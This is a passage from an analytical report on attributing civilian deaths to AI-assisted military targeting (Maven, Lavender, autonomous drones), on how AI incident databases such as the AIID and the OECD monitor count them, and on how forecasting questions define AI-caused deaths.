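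Some of the deadliest documented strikes took place in those nine months. Amnesty investigated five strikes that it says killed 14 civilians. Ten of the 14 died between October 16 and December 6, 2017, including three farmers who had been irrigating their land at night and were camping beside a road. AFRICOM denied killing any civilians in the October and November strikes and denied carrying out the December strike.

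Bot Mutiny lists two more changes mentioned in Shabibi's investigation. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors.

### Software that analysts switched off

The comparison counts every strike after December 2017 as part of the Maven period, but the software was hardly in use for part of that time. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes Manson's remark that "it may as well have been in a closet". The software processed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered when it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things, and the special operators disconnected it.

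The Maven team then sent someone who knew drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. The analysts' opinion improved after a live raid in which an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom they had all missed. Even then, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, and Manson told Hendrix that the system remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

This makes it unlikely that Maven caused much of the increase, at least in early 2018. It could have had a larger effect in 2019, when it worked better and more people trusted it. Maven was meant partly to find more targets and speed up strikes, so strikes would probably have risen if it worked, but looser rules would probably have had the same effect.

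### Data that would separate the causes

The first requirement is a list of the strikes that used AI, which the military may not have. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the US later sent his family a letter of condolence. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of those the officer had described.

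Some of the information probably exists elsewhere. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. Investigators could try to trace labelled products to particular strikes. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

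Even without such a list, it would help to compare Somalia with Yemen. Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints* reports that Trump also declared three parts of Yemen areas of active hostilities. Deaths per strike in Somalia rose by about a third. If they rose by a third in Yemen too, without Maven, the looser rules would be enough to explain the increase. If they stayed flat in Yemen, the cause would more likely be something particular to Somalia, possibly Maven. This comparison works only if the US was not using Maven in Yemen, but the software had spread to more than 60 sites by the end of 2018.

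The best evidence would be a record for each strike showing who or what first identified the target, which rules applied, who approved the strike and how close the nearest homes were. Researchers could then compare AI-assisted strikes with similar strikes made without AI in the same months. They would still have to check whether units used AI mainly for difficult targets, because that would make AI look more dangerous than it was.

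Such records rarely become public. The Intercept (2023) obtained the Pentagon's investigation of a 2018 strike that killed a woman and a child in Somalia, the first such investigation of a drone strike in Africa that it had published. AFRICOM no longer shares its casualty figures or civilian-harm assessments, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, a 2026 Antiwar.com report.

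### The van at Barisha

Manson's book does describe Maven's role in one strike from this period, though in Syria. On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

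The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The attack killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand, and surgeons later removed part of the arm. He said the men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and did not know a raid was under way.

According to a military file that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon, troops saw the van turn onto the road to the compound at 11:26 p.m., when American soldiers were 344 metres ahead of it. The van drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it, then hit it as it kept moving. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react, according to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). When the men ran from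 the van, the Americans fired at them again.

The Pentagon concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring the warning shots, and it rejected the claim that they were civilians. Its reviewers did not contact Barakat. They objected that photographs of the burnt van lacked metadata, the record of when and where a camera took a picture. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* found no earlier case of the military asking for metadata and noted that most social media services strip it from images. The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results.

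These are AI-assisted deaths, but Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. People decided that the men inside were hostile, and a more accurate detector would have marked the same van. It is harder to say whether the men would have lived without Maven. The van was driving towards American soldiers and, at 15 miles per hour, would have reached them in less than a minute, so somebody would probably have noticed it anyway. They might then have fired with less warning, or they might have seen three labourers at close range and let them go.

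### The case that AI lowers civilian harm

Looser rules and lower-level approval would probably make strikes more dangerous to civilians. Maven could have prevented some of that harm, in which case deaths per strike would have risen above 0.52 without it. The Somali figures can't rule this out, for the same reasons that they can't show Maven did damage. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm therefore doesn't establish that AI failed to reduce it.

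Some argue that AI could reduce civilian deaths because many of them result from mistakes. Analysts watch video for hours and miss things. Software that can find a person in the bushes could also find a child in a courtyard, and if it did so before the launch, the commander could wait. Better intelligence would then save lives even if people still made the decision to fire.

Supporters cite specific attacks that they say AI would have prevented. A member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul "would have been alive" if Google's resistance had not delayed the effort to put AI on military drone feeds. Maven had no part in that strike. Another, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" because it could have recognised patterns that people missed. Palantir claims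 more broadly that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

None of these is a measurement, and the first two are judgements by people who built the system about what it would have done in strikes where nobody used it. The military could test the Kabul claim by running Maven on the recorded video and checking whether it marked the civilians in time for the crew to hold fire. The broader claim that Maven prevents civilian deaths is least convincing for the years the Airwars comparison covers. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Later models are better, so poor results in 2018 don't show how well Maven works now.

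A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that software can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people overlook. But he considers the net effect unclear, partly because more efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes.

That second effect can easily outweigh the first. Strikes in Somalia increased about 2.4-fold. To keep civilian deaths at 25, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, from 0.39 to 0.16. If an AI system had halved deaths per strike, a great improvement by most standards, the total would still have risen to about 30.

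## How AI incident databases record these deaths

Armies publish little about their software, so people who want a total of AI-related deaths tend to start from public catalogues of AI incidents. The two largest are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both have entries on Gaza and on the Minab school, so the common complaint that these catalogues leave out war is wrong about them. But they count incidents rather than deaths, so a war that kills thousands barely affects their totals.

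### What the AI Incident Database lets in

Human editors compile the AIID from published reports. Atherton and McGregor, whose guide sets the database's but-for test, tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". The last category covers an air strike that an army plans and approves, but it is broad enough to also cover a benefits office that wrongly stops payments. The guide has no rule on war, though it gives detailed instructions on invented citations in court filings, cloned voices, self-driving cars and chatbot outages. Its list of material to exclude, which includes forecasts, general criticism of products and errors that occurred only in testing, does not mention military use.

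Editors ask the same questions about a strike as about any other event: what happened, whether AI was causally involved, who was harmed and how good the evidence is. They record allegations without ruling on them, so they include cases that a stricter compiler would reject. The AI Incident Database lists the Kargu-2 drone in Libya as Incident 121, and one of the four attached reports is The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). The UN panel behind the story never stated that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The alleged victims were soldiers, so the database doesn't limit its entries to civilian harm.

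Incident 672 in the AI Incident Database, *'Lavender' and 'The Gospel' AI Systems Reportedly Used in Gaza Targeting Operations*, covers four systems: Lavender, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and the unnamed program that estimated civilian deaths. The entry mentions "high civilian casualties" but gives no number of deaths or strikes. The database's page on Lavender lists no other incident.

The guide lets editors treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if a source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Under this rule, the bombing of thousands of houses in Gaza is recorded as one entry. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a record for every "post, image, transaction, or target", but they seem to have had scams and propaganda in mind, where a target is somebody who receives a message.

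Under the guide, editors can also give one event within a campaign its own record if its date, place or victims make it worth finding separately. The 2023 strike on Ibrahim Biari seems to qualify because it has a known date and place and killed at least 126 civilians. The database instead lists a New York Times article about the strike as one of nine reports under Incident 672, even though the AI used in the strike was an audio tool, not Lavender.

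The date of Incident 672 is also misleading. Editors chose April 3, 2024, the day +972 Magazine published its investigation, but much of the bombing the officers described happened in the autumn of 2023. Under the guide, editors should preferably use the date when harm first occurred, and use a publication date only as a last resort. A chart of incidents by year would put the Gaza entry in 2024 instead of 2023.

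The AI Incident Database lists the Minab strike as Incident 1492. The entry, *Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System Was Reportedly Implicated*, gives a toll of "at least 150 civilians" and lists Maven and Claude as the systems involved. Its description establishes only that Maven was part of the campaign's targeting workflow. That is not enough to meet the but-for test, which requires showing that the children would probably have lived without Maven. One of the entry's two attached reports is a Guardian article with a headline suggesting that people were wrong to blame AI.

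Albergotti had also reported that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab base was neither. Bloomberg's later report that Maven recommended the compound makes the listing easier to defend, but it isn't attached to the entry. The guide allows editors to reclassify or remove the entry if later evidence shows that AI had no part in the strike.

Both entries also have machine-assigned labels from a classification scheme developed at MIT. One label identifies what the reports present as the main cause of the risk, and it is "AI" for both Gaza and Minab. The editors did not find that AI was the main cause, and their but-for test doesn't require it to be. A researcher who used the label to select incidents with AI as the primary cause would include Minab, although no published account of the strike supports calling AI its primary cause.

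Ukraine's drones are harder to find in the database. In March 2026 it listed The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) as a report that wasn't attached to any incident. The article describes a pilot locking a Bumblebee drone onto a warehouse near the Russian border. The drone lost its radio link, kept flying and exploded against an outside wall, and nobody could tell whether it had hurt the Russian soldiers inside. Without a known casualty, editors may have seen no incident to record. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia four months later would be much easier to record, because they have a date, a place, a named victim and wreckage with an AI module in it.

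The database would probably exclude the Somali figures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the database's definition of an incident as "eventy", because a risk has to become an event before it counts. The current guide classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifying the cases behind it as an "issue", a separate kind of record for hazards. The rise from 25 to 79 civilian deaths after Maven's arrival is such a pattern. The attack on the van at Barisha has the date, victims and AI role that an incident needs, though editors would still have to decide whether the two men would have died without Maven.

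### The OECD's definition and its machine-written entries

The OECD's definition is broader than the AIID's. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. "Use" includes deliberate misuse. The definition has no but-for test and no exception for armed forces, although governments that adopt it may narrow its scope. A man's death could count even if the software only translated an intercepted phone call, as long as the translation helped put him on a target list.

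Under Perset and Aranda's draft, an incident is a "serious AI incident" if someone dies, wording they aligned with the EU's proposed AI law. They refer to a "series of events" partly so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The draft also defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The definition has no death threshold and the effect can be local and immediate, so the killing of 123 children in one town could plausibly qualify. Gaza is clearly a society that can't cope, but the whole war caused that, and the draft doesn't specify how large AI's share of the disruption must be.

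The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process in which nobody applies these definitions by hand to each event.

1. A news service called Event Registry gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events.
2. A small OpenAI language model discards the AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (which could lead to harm but haven't) and unrelated news.
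3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among them becomes the label for the event.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm.
5. Software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and in a notice on each entry it asks readers not to report the contents as its official view. An entry on a strike therefore means that a language model matched news coverage to the definition, not that the OECD has found AI responsible.

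The OECD's AI incident monitor includes AI-assisted strikes even when people approve them. Its entry *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* acknowledges that people make the final decisions but classifies the event as an incident because AI speeds up and informs those decisions. *Israel's AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza Leads to Mass Civilian Casualties* is also labelled an "AI incident" and lists death among the types of harm. The monitor includes soldiers' deaths as well, and *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) covers the two Russians whom Ukrainian drones reportedly killed near Bakhmut.

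### One strike, several entries

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. According to the methodology page, the software is likely to treat anything published later as a separate event. This is a particular problem for military cases, because investigations, official statements and legal findings often appear weeks or months after a strike.

The OECD has two entries for the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia gas station in July 2026. The first, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), is dated August 24. The second, *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), followed two weeks later, after the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, commented on the deaths. Adding up the deaths in the two summaries would count each person twice, giving a total of six.

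The error would be larger for Minab. The entry on Project Maven puts the toll at over 175, and the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) puts it at 165 to 180. Adding the low ends of the two tolls gives 340 deaths (175 + 165), more than twice the 157 that Airwars and the UN mission count as a minimum. A third entry, the OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), mentions the school bombing but gives no number.

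Other entries cover the campaign that included that strike. The OECD's *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026) covers roughly 900 strikes, and its *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* covers more than a thousand targets. Entries on Gaza include the Lavender entry and the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks*, which records a statement by UN experts. The OECD's *Palantir AI Systems Used in Israeli Military Operations Causing Civilian Harm* covers Gaza, Iran and Lebanon. The number of entries on a war depends more on how often the news covered it than on how many people died.

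The summaries also contain mistakes. One of the Minab entries attributes the "fatal targeting error" to Claude, though no published account connects Claude with the school's record. The Bakhmut entry calls those deaths the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat, but the main evidence is a drone maker's claim. The OECD's *Russian AI-Driven Drone Attacks Cause Civilian and Military Harm in Ukraine* (2025) combines a Russian unit's AI-enabled drones with large drone offensives that killed at least five people, and its summary doesn't establish that AI guided the drones that killed them. The OECD's *Assassination Attempts Target AI Drone Developers in Russia-Ukraine War* (2026) describes a car bombing and shootings that targeted people who build AI drones but were not carried out with AI.

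The underlying articles are not always reliable. According to the headline of an Egyptian newspaper article in the Lavender entry, the system led to the deaths of 37,000 Palestinians, but that figure is the reported number of people on Lavender's list, not the number killed.

The monitor has one advantage over the AIID for wars outside the English-speaking world, which is its coverage of non-English news. The articles under its Lavender entry are mostly in Turkish, Italian, Greek and Arabic, whereas more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English in March 2023 (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*).

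### CSET's direct link

Hoffmann and Frase wrote their paper for CSET, which wanted a consistent way to decide which incidents involve harm from AI. Their framework requires a "direct link" between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. This is stricter than the OECD's "directly or indirectly", but it doesn't require AI to be the only cause. The harm must be one that would not have occurred without the system or if the system had behaved differently. Deliberate harm qualifies, and so does harm from a system that works as its makers intended.

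CSET counts an accident only if AI helped cause it. It therefore excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train run by AI hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. CSET does count a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its software struggled to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the same reasoning, a death from a Russian Lancet drone would count if the drone's AI feature guided its final approach, but not if the operator had left the feature switched off.

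Minab is harder to classify because "had not been involved" and "had behaved differently" can lead to different answers. If planners would have struck the compound that morning without Maven, the deaths would have occurred even if Maven had not been involved. But if Maven had flagged the outdated record, someone might have taken the school off the list. Including "had behaved differently" therefore makes it easier to count Minab than it is under the AIID's test. It also risks counting every failure to catch a human mistake as harm by AI. The paper's glossary is narrower, requiring that the harm would not have occurred "without the behavior of the AI".

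A person's approval of a strike does not exclude it from the framework. CSET's staff sort incidents by three levels of autonomy. At the third level, a system suggests a decision and a human chooses to follow it, which fairly describes a target-recommendation system.

Hoffmann and Frase also discuss the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), whose name suggests a wider scope than AI harm alone. They found that its totals differed substantially from the AIID's, which they attributed to different definitions of AI harm and different ways of collecting cases. Research based on a repository may cover only part of it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, draws its taxonomy only from AIAAIC's privacy and ethical incidents, so it can't show how common military deaths are, even if the full repository includes them.

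### Why a war looks as small as a chatbot error

The AIID has another entry connected with Minab, under a separate incident number. After the strike, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly told people that a genuine photograph of the victims' graveyard came from an unrelated disaster. This harmed people trying to establish what had happened. The table compares this entry with the entries on the Minab strike and Gaza. The Gaza figure is assumed for illustration, since nobody knows how many people died in strikes on targets that Lavender or the Gospel proposed.

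| AIID entry | Incidents | Share of incidents | Deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots misidentify a photograph of graves | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| Minab school strike | 1 | 33% | 157 | 5% |
| Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza | 1 | 33% | 3,000 (assumed) | 95% |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that classifies 1,600 AIID incidents. Removing Incident 672, the Gaza entry, would take the assumed 3,000 deaths out of the record but lower the incident count by only one, or 0.06%.

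Splitting the incident up would change the incident count far more. If the 3,000 people had died in 1,000 separate strikes, and editors had been able to record each strike as its own incident, the database would hold 2,599 incidents, 38% of them from those strikes, with the same number of people killed. How editors define a single incident can therefore affect the count more than any rule about whether to include war.

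The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* sort a subset of incidents by sector. Two are in defence, and one of those meets CSET's definition of AI harm. Defence is level with real estate and far behind arts and entertainment, which has 35. The page also has charts showing whether incidents involved physical objects, concerned the entertainment industry or happened during a test, but none showing how many people died.

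Deaths should be among the easier harms to record, since Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators agreed about death more consistently than about any other harm. Their framework lets users record the number of people injured, but they left the severity and spread of harm for later work. The AIID's forms have fields for who built a system, who used it, who was harmed and which technology was involved. A death toll appears only if an editor writes it into the description, as with Minab.

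MIT's tracker partly fixes this. A language model scores each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, and users can search for the most severe ones. This would separate Minab from the chatbot mistakes. But a five-point scale can't show how much larger one death toll is than another, and if Minab and Gaza both scored 5, the scores wouldn't distinguish 157 deaths from 3,000. The Initiative reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but expects some incidents to remain misclassified.

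The tracker's headline findings still count incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports, for instance, that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, which a reader could easily mistake for half the harm. The Initiative also assesses every incident in the database for its effect on national security on a separate page, the *NatSec Incident View*, but military incidents remain in the other charts.

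Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT who worked on the tracker, told TIME that the AIID's lack of structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets". Atherton and McGregor themselves warn against treating the AIID as a census or using its counts to compare how safe technologies are. The database works as intended for finding out what happened in a particular case, but its totals are not a reliable measure of how much harm AI has done.

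### Where military cases do drop out

Some systems for deciding which AI incidents need a response do exclude war, as critics of the counts complain. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built one with eight criteria and tested it on ten incidents, including a case of military AI targeting. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, and the second is whether the incident is within scope. Gomez and colleagues took all their exclusions from existing regulation, which excludes military use. The targeting case therefore failed the second criterion and was classed as "discard", meaning that it needed no international response.

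The severity of the harm is not considered until the framework's fifth criterion. A strike would be excluded at an earlier criterion, regardless of how many people it killed.

The framework's fourth criterion addresses the boundary problem for incidents that stay in scope. It groups incidents that have the same root cause and occur within a set period, so that assessors can judge their combined harm. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from European rules that require financial firms to add together related computer failures. They applied it to sexual deepfakes, where each image might seem a moderate harm but the total was severe. The same method would suit a bombing campaign in which one system proposed many targets, but the military exclusion would remove the campaign from scope.

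### Casualty records with no field for AI

Organisations that count war deaths, such as the UN mission in Ukraine, keep careful tolls but have no standard field for recording whether AI helped to find, choose or hit the target.

Airwars has an unusually full record of Minab, last updated in October 2026. Its researchers reconstructed family trees to group siblings and link children to parents who had died with them. They also list at least 95 people wounded and damage to a pharmacy next to the school. The AIID has far less information on the victims but includes the names of the software.

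Researchers could combine the two kinds of record wherever both identify the same event, which for now they do for the Minab and Biari strikes. Together, the records give a minimum of 283 people killed (157 + 126) in two strikes where AI reportedly helped to propose or find the target. This method can't count the families who died in strikes on junior suspects identified by Lavender, because nobody has published a list of those strikes to match against the names of the dead.

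## Forecasting questions and their fine print

Incident database editors can study an event before deciding whether to count it, but forecasters have to choose their rule in advance, often years before anyone knows what the event will look like.

Since 2015, campaigners against autonomous weapons have warned that such weapons would make killing cheap and easy, usually without giving a number or a date. Forecasting sites and research groups instead ask for the probability that AI will kill a certain number of people by a certain year. The campaigners were worried about war and terrorism, but most of the forecasting questions have clauses that exclude ordinary killing in war.

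### Warnings about killer drones

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They expected the weapons to become feasible within years, not decades, and compared them to Kalashnikov rifles because any major military could mass-produce them cheaply. They thought terrorists and dictators would soon obtain the weapons and use them for assassinations or to kill people of a particular ethnic group.

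In November 2017, the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the letter with *Slaughterbots*, a short film set in the near future. An executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. He boasts that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians, and later students who had shared a political video. Russell's main argument, in the film and in later lectures, is that one person could launch a million weapons that find their own targets, whereas a million rifles need a million people to fire them.

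Some of this has come true. Small drones kill soldiers in Ukraine every day, and Russia has probably used fully autonomous ones since 2025. The physicist Anthony Aguirre once estimated that AI could push the cost of each death in war below $400. *What happens when war gets automated?*, by the charity Founders Pledge, compares that estimate with a current cost of about $1,000 for each Russian soldier killed by a Ukrainian drone. It also calls slaughterbots "a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields", which overstates the evidence, because human pilots still choose the targets of most drones there. For the same reason, the $1,000 figure mainly measures the cost of killing by remote control. Founders Pledge also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before it fires. If the reports are accurate, that drone is the closest match yet to the ones in the film.

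The film's attackers chose their victims by what they had done online, and Lavender similarly scored people partly by their WhatsApp groups. But the killing in Gaza was very different from the film because officers approved each name and aircraft dropped ordinary bombs. Founders Pledge writes that AI let Israel identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. That is about right for identifying targets, but the number struck per day was only two to four times higher than in earlier campaigns.

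The 2015 letter covered weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. On most readings, it also doesn't cover the Tomahawks at Minab, most drones in Ukraine, or bombs dropped on a house that software proposed as a target and an officer approved. The campaigners were right that cheap drones would spread and that full autonomy was close. They paid much less attention to target-recommendation systems, which have probably contributed to far more civilian deaths so far.

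No known attack resembles the swarm massacres in the film. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke studied whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. Their two main scenarios are swarms and the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons, but they also discuss barriers and disincentives that might prevent the swarm scenario.

The Metaculus user Wombat based the forecasting question *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict* on the film and gave it a 2035 deadline. Metaculus users put the probability at 68% in November 2024 and 80% in October 2025, and Founders Pledge reported 75% in 2026. Battlefield deaths in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran don't count, because the question covers only killings outside military conflict. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, resolved as no.

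Forecasters may also be behind on what armies already have. In August 2025, the median forecast from 17 participants in Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous* (2025) was May 2031. Russia, a G-20 member, has probably already fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Forecasters were too hopeful about companies as well. The Metaculus user Anthony asked in *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (2018) how many would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The community's estimate was about six, and the answer was two.

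### What the main questions count

An event can fit a question's headline and still fail its criteria. A Forecasting Research Institute survey asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models.

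The criteria for questions about deaths mostly concern what people did. The Metaculus question on whether an AI malfunction will kill 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032 requires unexpected behaviour and excludes cases involving human orders or negligence. Metaculus users put the probability at 80% in January 2025, with the middle half of forecasts between 67% and 85%. It was still 80% in October 2025, when 141 people had taken part. The probability for a version with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage rose from 25% in October 2024 to 40% a year later, though only 41 people had forecast it.

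Nicholas Carlini's question, copied in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, treats a person who reviews and approves the AI's work as at fault. His *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) also defines an AI system, for all his questions, as one that doesn't receive human input, so military software whose proposals need an officer's approval may not qualify.

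Carlini (2025) later reviewed his readers' answers. Many of those who expected little damage argued that nobody would connect AI directly to critical infrastructure within six years. None of the comments he quotes on this question mentions war, although +972 Magazine had published its account of Lavender ten months earlier.

Failing to check the AI has the opposite effect in another Manifold market, on an incident that costs $1 billion or kills 100 people, with each death counted as $10 million. When a commenter asked about a case where people neglected the regular checks their contract required, the market's creator called it "a clear YES". The disaster must follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and must be one that would not have happened without the AI. The system must also be more advanced than a simple program for a task such as speech recognition. An unintended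 strike by AI-led military hardware counts only if manual direction would have avoided it. In October 2025, 71 traders put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. Manifold's traders mostly bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

Some question writers avoid judging the cause themselves by asking whether others have blamed AI. dschwarz and will_aldred, in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), asked Metaculus users whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The crowd gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

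Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* applies the same idea to a wider set of disasters and names weapons among them. A "yes" resolution requires an official report or a major news organisation to state that the use or misuse of a deployed AI system was "a primary cause" of at least 1,000 deaths, in one incident or a clearly linked chain. People may share responsibility, but a finding that blames human error alone doesn't count. One trader bought "yes" and posted a New York Times article about AI weapons in Ukraine. The market's probability was 73% in February 2026, with six traders.

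The market's title begins with "MIT AI Risk Initiative", but a Manifold user wrote it and borrowed only a definition of loss of life from the Initiative. That definition covers both deliberate and accidental deaths. The Initiative's own forecasting work is a survey of experts with a far higher threshold for harm. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. One of the five highest combined cyberattacks, mass harm and the development or use of weapons. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to quantify, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

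One option in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* was a deadly incident involving autonomous military equipment, and a single death was enough to qualify. But a system that kills its intended target "doesn't count as an incident", and the criteria also exclude operators' errors. A trader suggested that the war in Ukraine might already have produced a qualifying incident. The creator replied that he had heard of none and repeated that killing the intended target isn't an incident. The option stood at 62% in April 2025.

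A series of markets on AI disasters before 2040 has a similar exception for obedience. The AI must be the main cause and do something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. A disaster doesn't count if the AI was correctly following the orders of somebody authorised to give them. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists the series. In April 2025 the prices ranged from 78% for 100 deaths to 7% for a billion, with 1,000 deaths at 60%.

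Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, about a million deaths, has the plainest exclusion. It doesn't count deaths that result from human decisions with AI merely as a tool or assistant, to which the creator added "(war, etc)". It also excludes incidents where the operators knew the risks and ignored them.

Ordinary killing in war does count under at least two questions. One is a Manifold market on a "massive catastrophe" before 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage directly attributable to AI. A disaster qualifies if people used AI's capabilities to cause it, including in a conflict. The market stood at 32% in early 2025. Another Manifold market, *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers*, covers the war in Ukraine. Deaths that the drones' operators intended count, but only if a swarm of at least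 five autonomous drones killed the soldiers. The seven Russian V2U drones that reportedly attacked together in May 2025 would qualify as a swarm if nobody was steering them. Thirteen traders put the probability at 23% in September 2024.

Other question writers put off defining which deaths count. The title of Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* goes on to specify "agentic human deaths from AI", without defining "agentic". The creator had not yet chosen a method for identifying the deaths. A commenter asked whether 100 deaths from errors by AI medical assistants would count, or whether AI had to blow up an office building. Five traders had nevertheless pushed the market's probability to 87% by April 2026.

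### Gaza, Ukraine and Minab under seven rules

The table applies seven of these questions to the three main wartime cases, regardless of when each question opened or closed, because some closed before Minab and others opened after the worst of the bombing in Gaza. Carlini's question has no single threshold, so "met" would mean at least 100 deaths. Each cell gives the clause or fact that decides the answer.

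| | Metaculus: malfunction, 100 deaths | Carlini: AI at fault | Manifold: 100 lives or $1 billion | Manifold: blamed for 1,000 deaths | Manifold: 2025 incidents | Manifold: rogue AI, 1 million deaths | Manifold: massive catastrophe, 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Not met: people ordered the strikes | Undecidable: was a 20-second check a review? | Not met: operators intended the strikes | Undecidable: was AI "a primary cause"? | Not met: no autonomous equipment | Not met: war excluded | Not met: too few deaths |
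| Ukraine | Not met: no known event with 100 deaths | Not met: people chose or programmed the targets | Not met: no known event with 100 deaths | Not met: no published finding | Undecidable: what was the "intended target"? | Not met: war excluded | Not met: too few deaths |
| Minab | Not met: human negligence | Not met: people reviewed and signed off | Undecidable: would it have happened without AI? | Not met: fewer than 1,000 deaths | Not met: operator error | Not met: war excluded | Not met: too few deaths |

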